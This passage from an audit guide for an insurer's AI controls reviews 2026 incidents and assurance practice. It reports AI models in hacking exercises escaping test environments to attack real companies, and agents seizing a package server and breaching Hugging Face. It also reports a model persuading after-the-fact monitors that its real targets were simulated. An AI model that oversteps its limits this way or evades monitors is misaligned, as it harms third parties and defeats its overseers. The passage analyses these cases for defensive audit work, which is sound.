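IARPA's programme separated these roles similarly. Its research teams built the detectors, and separate evaluation teams tested them on models the researchers had not seen. Reese and colleagues also recommend that organisations have a dedicated AI red team (specialists who attack systems with permission) or use a certification body before they deploy models in critical systems. An insurer with 14 models probably can't justify a permanent team, but it could pay for a few weeks of testing a year.

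If a test fails, the auditors should not write the new detection rule, because they would later have to audit their own work. They also should not test the alarms every week, because regular testing is itself a control and belongs to the security or risk staff. The auditors can check the results of those tests and plant a few attacks of their own without telling the staff.

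## Incidents and scans of deployed systems

Auditors can plant only the attacks they have thought of. They can learn of others from reports of real incidents, which also show which controls fail at companies that know AI systems better than the insurer does. The five cases below are all from 2026, and most of the accounts come from the companies involved.

### Test environments with an open connection

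AI developers measure a model's hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a secret. They turn off the model's usual safeguards to see what it can do, so only the network's settings keep it away from real systems. Irregular, an Israeli company, builds these exercises for several large developers. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes an exercise in which the simulated network had live internet access and the made-up target company shared its name with a real website. The model attacked the simulated company in nearly every run, but it targeted the real website in a handful of them.

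Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's prompts wrongly told its models they had no internet access, and attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between two companies. In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a second exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed in about an hour. In a third, an unreleased model broke into another company's application and stopped only when it concluded that the target was real.

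Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the intrusions at the time. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and found all three cases by the next day. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three victims before it published its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The review covered 141,006 runs, but Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant ones, and the agent missed some. Anthropic's September assessment added a fourth incident, which happened in January but was discovered only in August. The company then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. Anthropic's first search, like an access test based on the insurer's registry, relied on an incomplete list of things to check.

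Irregular's other customers had the same problem. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark model exploited a vulnerability at another company, and that Meta learned of the incident from Irregular. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google's model got into one company in May by working out a password, and into two others with login details it found in public repositories. OpenAI also reports that its models had internet access because of a misconfiguration at Irregular.

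Nobody had checked every route to the internet before the exercises began. Auditors could have tested for internet access in a few minutes by trying to connect from inside the environment to an outside address they controlled. Reading transcripts would have been a poor substitute. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, so a random sample of 300 transcripts would have had at most a 3 percent chance of including one. Irregular also points out that monitoring tools flag much of what the models are supposed to do, because their task is to attack something. Connection records should be easier to monitor, because a closed network should have no outside connections.

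The auditors would first have to establish whether the network was meant to be closed. Irregular considers controlled internet access necessary for some realistic exercises, so the auditors should compare Irregular's setup documents with what the developer believes it has ordered. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. A test for an open connection would have found nothing wrong, because the access was intended. When access is intended, auditors need a list of permitted destinations and should try to reach one that is not on it.

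The insurer doesn't run hacking exercises, but its engineers should be converting old model files on an isolated machine. The auditors can test that isolation in the same way.

### An alert that did not stop the run

The OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's review began with alerts that staff did read. OpenAI was running hacking exercises in closed environments, where AI agents could download software packages from an internal server. Many jobs shared one password for this server. In its technical report, OpenAI gives the following sequence:

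- 27 June: A monitoring tool reports suspicious activity in the research network. Responders trace it to agents that are misusing the package server, but the on-call staff advise that the run need not stop.
- 5 July: After the server crashes, a second alert leads responders to discover that agents have taken administrator control of it. OpenAI takes the server offline and begins to remove the shared password from new jobs and block the vulnerable paths.
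- 7 July: The exercises resume.
- 8 July: Agents begin to reach the public internet, through a different flaw in the same software.
- 11 to 13 July: Agents break into parts of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, looking for material that would help them solve the exercises.
- 19 July: OpenAI notices suspicious activity and connects it to Hugging Face the next day.

An alert flagged the activity on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but the response failed because staff confirmed the activity and let it continue. An auditor who followed that alert to closure would have found this and could have asked what rule staff applied. The insurer needs a written rule on which findings require staff to stop a job and who makes that decision at night.

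OpenAI's July repair blocked the known flaw, but agents could still reach the package server, and the server could still reach the internet. An auditor who retested only the blocked paths would have passed the repair.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion into the company's own systems. A malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses to run code on a machine that processed datasets. The intruder then collected passwords and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort alerts, detected the intrusion that week. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend cover had been weak.

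Hugging Face had not adequately isolated the machines that open strangers' files. To test for this weakness, auditors could upload a dataset containing harmless code that tries to contact an internal test address. They could also list every password available on the machine that processes the dataset. The insurer's collection software opens attachments from the public all day, so its auditors should run the same checks there.

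During its investigation, Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 logged events, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. The insurer's auditors can ask whether the security team has ever tested its analysis tools on an old attack log.

### A malicious package in an AI gateway

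LiteLLM is a software package that passes requests from an organisation's programs to language models. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), attackers published two malicious versions on 24 March 2026. The maintainers believe the attackers stole login details through a compromised security scanner in LiteLLM's build system. The attackers then bypassed the normal release process and uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. The packages searched for passwords and cloud keys and sent them to an outside address.

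Users noticed the attack because their machines crashed. Trend Micro explains that a bug in the malicious code made it start copies of itself endlessly. A more careful attacker might have gone undetected for much longer.

LiteLLM states that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives about three hours. Snyk also reports roughly 3.4 million downloads a day. At an even rate, that is about 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes or 425,000 in three hours, though many would have been of older versions. LiteLLM warns that anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC may be affected. An auditor checking the insurer's build records should use that longer period.

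LiteLLM's official ready-made server image was safe because it pins each package to an exact version, while the victims' builds accepted the newest version. The insurer's auditors can look for this weakness by exporting the package list of every build, including packages that other packages bring in, and flagging any package without a fixed version and hash as an exception. They can also publish a harmless new version of an internal test package and see which builds install it without anyone's approval.

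A pinned package doesn't receive security fixes until someone updates it, so the insurer has to enforce its patch deadlines as well. The insurer could wait a few days before accepting any new release that doesn't fix an urgent flaw. That delay would have kept out both malicious versions.

A hash check against PyPI would not have helped, because PyPI would have listed the malicious package's own hash. After the incident, the maintainers checked earlier releases by comparing each package with its source code. The way the attackers got in is also relevant to the insurer because its security tools have passwords too, so its export of service identities should include the scanners.

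### Unauthorised use of a restricted model

In April 2026, a group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not offered to the public. According to Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, one member was a contractor for Anthropic. The group used leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to work out where to find the model, and still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, so it may well have learned of the problem from someone outside the company.

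This account is second-hand and leaves out much of what an auditor would want to know. It seems that someone with a vendor login could reach a model that the vendor's staff were not supposed to use, and that the model's obscure location was part of its protection. Auditors can test for this by giving a tester a vendor test account and the exact address of a model outside the vendor's contract. The system should still refuse the request.

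The group could use the model, which is less serious than having its weights, because Anthropic could still cut off access.

### Extraction through thousands of accounts

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account, which could pass for ordinary use.

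The accounts were recognizable as a group because they sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, and some shared payment methods and timing. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign, the largest of the three, while it was still running. Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes a later and much larger campaign to Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July and a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them and can require suspicious users to prove their identity. It also has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes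 the answers less useful for training.

Checks on new accounts had failed, and so had the ability to recognise that many accounts belonged to one customer. The insurer's planted extraction test used a single account, so it would reveal neither weakness. The auditors should repeat it with 20 accounts that share a payment card and split the requests among them. After the security team blocks the first account, the auditors can see whether the team finds the other 19.

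A campaign against the insurer could be far smaller. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek in February, which equals three days of the insurer's total traffic. Spread over 90 days, they would come to about 1,700 a day, or 3 percent of the insurer's requests, which managers could easily mistake for business growth.

### Who noticed, and when

| Case | Control that failed | How someone noticed | Delay | Audit test |
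|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's test environments | Check of internet routes before each exercise | Developers and Irregular reviewed old runs | Up to about seven months | Try to reach an outside address from inside |
| OpenAI's exercises | Rule for stopping a run after an alert | OpenAI's staff saw suspicious activity | 11 days after agents reached the internet | Follow alerts to closure, and retest the whole route after a repair |
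| Hugging Face's data pipeline | Isolation of machines that open uploaded files | The company's own alerts | Days | Upload a dataset with harmless code |
| LiteLLM | Fixed package versions at users, and protection of the publishing account | The malicious code crashed machines | Hours at most | Release a harmless test package, and see which builds install it |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Limits on a vendor's access | Apparently an outside report | Weeks | Request a model outside the vendor's contract |
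| Extraction from Claude | Account checks, and links between accounts | Anthropic analysed its traffic | During the campaign for MiniMax, unpublished for the others | Plant extraction requests from many linked accounts |

In half of these cases, discovery depended on an outside report, another company's disclosure or an attacker's mistake. That is a good reason for the insurer's auditors to spend time on planted tests.

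### What a scan counts

Incident reports describe individual failures, while scans check thousands of systems for the same weakness. To find exposed model servers, a scanning program sends a request to a long list of internet addresses and records which ones reply as serving software would. This gives a count of reachable servers, many of which may not be exploitable.

Scans can overcount vulnerable servers. A reachable server may require a login before it does anything useful, be a decoy, or have no model loaded. Researchers usually can't legally test an attack on other people's systems, so they often infer a flaw from the version number in the reply, but some suppliers fix flaws without changing that number. A scan that runs for months can also count one machine several times if its address changes. Scans can undercount too, because they miss servers that reply only to approved addresses.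 An intruder already inside the network can reach those servers.

In one of Anthropic's incidents, an unreleased model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. These numbers do not measure how many targets were vulnerable, because the model was looking for a single way in and did not test them all.

The insurer's auditors have permission to test their own systems more closely than a public scan does. Suppose they scan the insurer's addresses from outside and six servers reply. Four require a login, one is the security team's decoy, and one answers a question about claims without a login. A public scan would have counted six exposed servers, but only the last is an exception for missing logins. The auditors should still ask why the four servers that require a login are reachable from outside, since a future flaw in the login software would expose them too.

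Results from scans of model-sharing sites need similarly careful interpretation. In the spring of 2026, Ali and Case found 41 malicious uploads, about one in 3,500 of the models they scanned. At that rate, if the insurer chose 30 models a year at random, it would download a malicious one about once in 118 years. But engineers don't choose at random, and attackers often imitate the names of models that people are looking for. The count also depends on what the detector can recognise. The insurer's Safetensors rule should keep the code in most malicious files from running.

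Attackers also scan for exposed credentials. Anthropic's September report on misuse describes one criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords, using software that reported the ones it had verified. OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials in one public dataset. The insurer's auditors can search its own apps, public code and shared datasets in the same way. When they find a key, they should ask its owner whether it still works, because a working key gives access to anyone who finds it, while a revoked one is a sign of carelessness.

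### Which incidents become public

These cases don't show how often such failures happen, because a failure appears in the record only if someone notices it and then discloses it. Irregular said it told all the relevant AI companies in late July (TechCentral.ie, *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*). Google confirmed its three incidents only in September, to the Wall Street Journal, and said it had not thought they warranted public disclosure because they caused no harm. Until then, Google had been one of the few AI companies with no disclosed lapse (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*), and an auditor would have been wrong to treat that as a sign of better controls.

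The Record notes that Irregular has still not given a total number of incidents, and instead uses terms such as "several" and "a handful". Irregular's account also traces the issue to a single exercise, whereas Anthropic describes three incidents in three different exercises. Most insurers would publish even less, so there is more public information about AI developers and software suppliers than about the organisations that use their products.

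The companies that write these accounts also have a stake in how readers see them. Irregular stresses that the real website lacked several common security measures, which may be true but does not excuse the open connection. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses of extraction and uses its findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly before its article appeared. Anthropic's traffic counts are probably sound, since it holds the logs, but outsiders can't check how it linked the accounts to particular companies. The counts also include questions that some of these companies forwarded from their own customers, and not all of those became training data.

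First accounts of incidents often change as well. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face later added findings about customer content and corrected what it had said about the length of the attack and the outside software involved. Anthropic changed its explanation of its own incidents more substantially. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had believed that the targets were simulated. In September, it concluded that Claude had disregarded considerable evidence that the targets were real, and that Anthropic had relied too heavily on what the model said it believed. Auditors who use an incident report as evidence should record its date and check for a later version.

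Every audit test in the table looks obvious in hindsight. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on its own incidents and found that those that block actions in real time would reliably have caught the behaviour. This result is encouraging, but Anthropic built the monitors knowing what had happened. Some of its monitors that read the model's reasoning after the fact still missed the Mythos 5 case because they too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

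A fairer way to judge an audit plan is to give someone who hasn't read the incident report a description of the system as it was before the incident, and ask which ten tests they would run first. If checking the internet connection is on the list, the failure was reasonably foreseeable. If it would have been the fiftieth test, an auditor on an 80-day engagement might never have reached it. The insurer's auditors can do this with their own work program, and record the tests that find nothing, which incident reports never mention.

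## Outside reports, auditor access and surveys of audit practice

The insurer's auditors can export settings and plant attacks in their own company's systems, but they usually can't do either at a vendor. If the insurer also rents a hosted model, which runs on its developer's machines, to translate claim letters, its auditors will have to rely largely on what outside assessors found there. The developer will probably send the auditors a SOC 2 report and one or two certificates.

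### What the reports and certificates cover

In a SOC 2 attestation report, an outside accounting firm gives its formal opinion on a vendor's controls under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The vendor describes its own system and chooses the controls. The report must cover security, and the vendor decides whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The criteria are general, so a vendor can meet them without listing any control specific to model weights or poisoned data.

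A Type I report gives an opinion on the controls at a single date. A Type II report also covers operating effectiveness over a period, commonly six to 12 months, and lists each test with its result. The insurer's own 90-day access rule, which stopped working in March, would have passed in a Type I report dated February.

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate confirms that an organisation has a system for managing information security, through which it assesses risks, chooses controls, checks them and corrects faults. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year in between. It contains no test results, so the insurer's auditors should also ask for the statement of applicability, in which the vendor lists the controls it uses and explains why it left others out. They should check the certificate's scope too, because a company can certify just one office or product.

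ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to the management of AI. Assessors look at, for example, who is responsible for an AI system, how the organisation judges the system's effects on people, and how it manages data quality. A company can do all this well and still leave its model weights accessible to every engineer.

The Cloud Security Alliance runs an assurance scheme called STAR for AI, based on its AI Controls Matrix. At the first level, a vendor answers a questionnaire about its own controls and publishes the answers. The answers are inquiry evidence, the weakest kind, although a false public answer would embarrass the vendor. The next level adds an outside assessment, such as ISO 42001 certification.

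Gomez and colleagues point out that AI developers already list SOC 2 and ISO certificates on their websites. They found little evidence that outside assurance covers a developer's overall governance or its compliance with its own safety framework.

### Reading a SOC 2 report for a rented model

The first few pages of a Type II report give the assessor's opinion. In this example, the translation vendor received an unqualified opinion, which means its controls met the criteria overall. Individual tests may still have failed, so the insurer's auditors need to read to the end.

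| What to look up | What the auditors find | What they do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1 October to 30 September, while the insurer's year ends on 31 December | Ask the vendor for a letter about the last three months, and note that no assessor tested them |
| Systems in scope | The service that answers requests, but not a newer service for fine-tuning | Find out whether any team has sent letters to the fine-tuning service |
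| Excluded subcontractors | The cloud company that owns the machines | Obtain that company's own report, and check that its scope includes those machines |
| Exceptions | 2 of 25 sampled leavers kept their access for too long | Ask what the two could reach, and whether they used it |
| Controls left to the customer | Customers must protect their access keys and cancel those of former staff | Test these controls at the insurer |

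If the assessor chose the 25 leavers at random, the true failure rate could be as high as 23 percent (the 95 percent upper bound), even though the assessor found only two failures. The vendor's reply in the report may say that it has since removed both accounts, but that doesn't show how many of the other leavers still have access.

Auditors often skip the last row of the table because the duties are in an appendix and the vendor's assessor did not test them. Suppose the insurer has issued 40 keys for the translation service and three belong to people who have left, which no assessor at the vendor could have discovered. Anyone who holds one of those three keys can send requests at the insurer's expense and perhaps read stored translations.

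A vendor's report can have a larger gap where subcontractors are involved. The vendor may leave a subcontractor out if the report states the subcontractor's role and the controls the vendor expects it to run. The subcontractor's own report may in turn leave out another company. The auditors should trace the claim letters from one company to the next, up to the machines that store them, and include any contractors who can read customers' requests.

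Theft of the vendor's weights would mainly harm the vendor. It matters to the insurer only if the vendor has fine-tuned a model on the insurer's letters, because the weights may then contain claimants' details. For ordinary translation, the auditors can concentrate on who reads and keeps the text.

### The case for internal audit at AI developers

A customer sees a summary that the vendor paid for, but the vendor's internal auditors, if it has any, could see the underlying records. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that companies building the most capable models should set up such a function, reporting to the board. Schuett's reasons were that dangerous abilities can appear in these models unnoticed, the risks are hard to assess, and developers did not seem to follow best practices in risk governance. Internal auditors could identify ineffective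 practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and act as a contact for whistleblowers.

Schuett also acknowledged that audits slow people down, that senior management can capture the audit function, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practices. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues broke the proposal down into choices about what to audit, who should do it, how often, and with what access.

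They rate model-level audits as the most expensive and the most likely to delay releases, and governance-level audits as the cheapest. They favour combining these with system-level audits, so that auditors can compare what the board believes with the engineers' records.

### Who should do the work, and how often

A developer can employ its own auditors, hire a firm to do everything, or keep a chief audit executive and bring in specialists for particular jobs. Employees know the systems and work inside the company's security perimeter, but outsiders may doubt their independence. A hired firm starts quickly and brings tested methods, but it needs access from outside the perimeter and may also want to sell the company consulting or software. Gomez and colleagues prefer the mixed arrangement and cite Monzo, a British bank that moved from a fully outsourced function in 2018 to a largely in-house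 one by 2024.

Monzo's example shows that a young technology company can change its arrangement as it grows, but Gomez and colleagues have no data on which arrangement finds more faults. The mixed model is probably the only realistic one for the insurer, which has one machine-learning specialist on its audit team.

The example of mixed work at a developer is less convincing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence. This protects secrets, but getting written answers from the company under review is still inquiry, even when the questions are detailed.

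Across industries, auditors typically review high-risk areas every year, moderate risks every 12 to 24 months and low risks every two to three years. But Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major new AI model comes out about every 110 days, so three could come out between yearly audits. Threats also change quickly. In August 2025, Anthropic described criminals who used its model for cyberattacks but closely directed the work themselves. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out most of the work.

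At 80 days per engagement, auditing one area every quarter would take 320 working days a year, more than a full-time auditor has, and the engineers would have to sit through four rounds of interviews. Gomez and colleagues therefore reserve quarterly audits for the riskiest areas or the months after a serious incident, and suggest rapid reviews when something unexpected happens.

They see continuous auditing, in which software tests controls all the time, as a good fit for system-level controls, such as a nightly comparison of approved access with actual permissions. Someone then has to audit the comparison script. Updating the audit plan takes far less work than doing the audits, and the IIA's guidance recommends reviewing the plan's risk assessment at least quarterly. The insurer's plan should change when a team trains a new model or rents one, even if the next full audit is months away.

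The objection about speed therefore applies most strongly to full audits of every release, and only weakly to a nightly script or one well-chosen test of an outgoing connection. The objection about skills is harder to answer. A general auditor can compare two lists of accounts, but may not realise that an account with permission to edit the filtering rules can also be used to poison the training data. Schuett's worry about capture applies to any in-house function, and Gomez and colleagues note that independence is harder to preserve in founder-led companies. In such companies, a reporting line to the board helps only if the board is willing to overrule the founder.

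### Tiers and clean rooms

The IIA requires that internal auditors have unrestricted access, which at an AI developer would let them see some of the company's most valuable files. Gomez and colleagues sort the evidence into four types and suggest a different form of access for each.

| Type of evidence | Examples | Suggested access | What auditors lose without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | Ordinary company systems | The ability to plan the audit and identify who decides |
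| Procedural | System documents, written procedures | Ordinary systems under a confidentiality agreement, with restrictions on documents | Any judgement on whether a control's design is adequate |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Controlled access, with supervision when reading staff communications | Evidence that people follow the procedures |
| Technical | Weights, logs, configurations, test results | A clean room, with limited time and monitoring | Most assurance about systems, and all of it about models |

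Their tiered model gives governance documents to general auditors and sensitive material to a smaller group of technical evaluators. The evaluators work in a clean room, an isolated environment where they can examine files but not remove them. It has no outside network connection, disables the clipboard, external drives and screen capture, and logs everything the evaluators do. To examine the most sensitive items, such as the keys that decrypt weights, they would have to visit a secure room at the developer's headquarters. US competition authorities and intelligence agencies use similar arrangements for trade secrets and classified files.

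A developer can also limit an outside auditor's time and number of queries. OpenAI did this when Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. The limits would have made it hard to copy the reasoning in bulk.

A competent outsider should be able to check audit evidence, but clean rooms make this harder. If no file can leave the room, the auditors' working papers have to stay there too, and the people who later review the audit need permission to enter. The developer should arrange for both before the audit begins. It should also add the auditors' accounts to the access list, since a thief could use an auditor's password as easily as an engineer's.

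Gomez and colleagues include model weights among the evidence for reasonable assurance, and give the example of checking that the deployed model matches the one that passed its safety evaluation. Auditors can do this without reading the weights, because an approved script can compute the hash where the file is stored and show them only the result. None of the insurer's tests required the auditors to remove a copy of the model. Audits of security controls can therefore go further than audits of model behaviour before they need access to the developer's secrets.

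If the company still refuses technical access, Gomez and colleagues say the auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions. A report stating that the auditors did not see the outgoing network rules is more useful to a board than a confident one based on policies.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, two developers started giving external assessors desks and logins. The assessors don't report to the developer's board, and the developer chooses them, but they can publish, which internal auditors normally can't.

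Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the withheld material.

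A month later, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides METR and Apollo Research, they are Transluce, which studies how AI systems behave, and Goodfire, which examines what happens inside a model when it works. The arrangements vary widely:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
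| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it may interview |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on trial and error | Covers that one run, with a second assessment still under discussion |
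| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | The quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, to monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for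 such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Apollo Research also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Requiring corroboration is reasonable because auditors shouldn't rely on interviews alone, but OpenAI also controls much of the material that could corroborate a claim. Apollo can publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), so readers should at least learn which questions it could not answer.

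Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not let the company decide so much of what investigators examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the objection is sound under the IIA's test, which requires unrestricted access and freedom from interference. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closer but does not fully meet that test, because Anthropic also picks its evaluators and withholds some information.

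Independence also depends on funding. METR takes donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it model access and computing credits. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Its partnership with the consulting firm Accenture will be a harder case. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing embedded evaluation, and that there is no settled way to fund independent work.

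Deep access has already produced findings that outsiders could not have reached. In November, METR published an analysis based on about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and on staff interviews. An Anthropic co-founder described the analysis as separate from the embedded programme. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated how much AI development had sped up, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Redactions kept METR from publishing its more detailed estimates, so readers can't fully check them. The insurer's auditors could similarly compare what management tells the board with what engineers tell management.

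Access also gives auditors more material than a small team can read. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days in total at OpenAI. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they called significantly worse than that of human researchers. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs made a similar point about Anthropic's arrangement in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He said that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and that six people will leave something unreviewed. Krell's company sells security services, but his point about staffing is hard to dispute.

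Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments at OpenAI tests whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Their announced subjects also don't include the storage of weights, service identities or limits on outgoing traffic, so the presence of embedded assessors gives customers no evidence about those controls.

### Surveys and published audits

Evidence of what internal auditors do with AI systems is weaker than the guidance on what they should do. Gomez and colleagues cite research finding that internal audit teams often lack digital skills, and note that even high-risk industries rarely document audits more frequent than once a year. They also cite surveys in which people trusted assurance more when it came from outside the organisation, but those surveys measure reputation and can't show whether outside auditors find more faults.

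The number of auditors who say they "work with AI" in a survey depends on how the question was worded. It may include auditors who only used a chatbot to summarise interviews, or who reviewed an AI policy without ever looking at an access list. A useful survey would ask respondents whether they had tested a control on a deployed model in the past year, and what kind of evidence they obtained. Consultancies run many of these polls, often among their own clients, and the insurer's audit committee should read the results as market research because consultancies also sell the training and audit support that a skills gap would call for.

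Public audit offices provide better evidence because they publish their criteria and name the bodies they examine. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022) covered governance, data, privacy and general IT controls such as access rights. Only three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. Problems with the other six included weak control over the algorithms' performance, possible bias, and the risk of data leaks or unauthorised access. Most of these systems were much simpler than a language model, but their access failures were similar to the insurer's.

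The US Government Accountability Office reported in December 2023 that 20 federal agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, and that 15 of the 20 lists had missing or inaccurate information. The review did not test security, but it suggests that the insurer's two unregistered models are not unusual.

### What the law requires

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI helps developers show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to providers of the most capable models. Gomez and colleagues explain that under Commitment 8, signatories must make someone responsible for assurance about how they assess and control systemic risks, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The code mentions a head of internal audit as one possible choice, but doesn't specify whether the auditors should be employees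 or an outside firm.

Commitment 6, on security, requires signatories to define which attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. The accompanying measures include a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, which would have exposed the forgotten copies at the insurer. The commitment exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

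The insurer almost certainly falls outside this chapter. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on 10 million letters would use far less. The insurer's auditors can still use the register of copies as a criterion.

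California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report certain serious incidents. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer, and how internal governance ensures that they follow their own procedures. The law does not require developers to have an internal audit function.

Two more Californian laws, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, regulate AI auditors. They define a covered AI audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that an organisation needs to comply with state law. This is close to the system-level work that internal auditors of AI controls do, although state law may not require every important control. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* stresses that neither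 law forces a company to have an audit, but having one may reduce the company's liability if its AI causes harm.

From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or carry out covered audits. They can't evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. They also can't take on an audit if a financial, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. An employee of the insurer might well fail that last condition, so the insurer should ask its lawyers before it presents an internal report as a covered audit. The governor has since ordered the state to bring some deadlines forward by about a year, and to consider placing state-approved verifiers inside AI companies.

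The Business Software Alliance, a software trade association, objected that California was creating its own audit regime while national and international standards were still developing, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. OpenAI supported both laws. The concern about conflicting rules is reasonable, but the registration requirements refer to ISO and NIST standards, which should limit the differences.

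Registered auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. If those documents include claim letters or customers' prompts, the audit file would keep them almost a decade beyond the insurer's 30-day limit on request logs. An auditor can avoid most of this extra retention by keeping hashes, record numbers and short extracts without names, and leaving the letters where they are.
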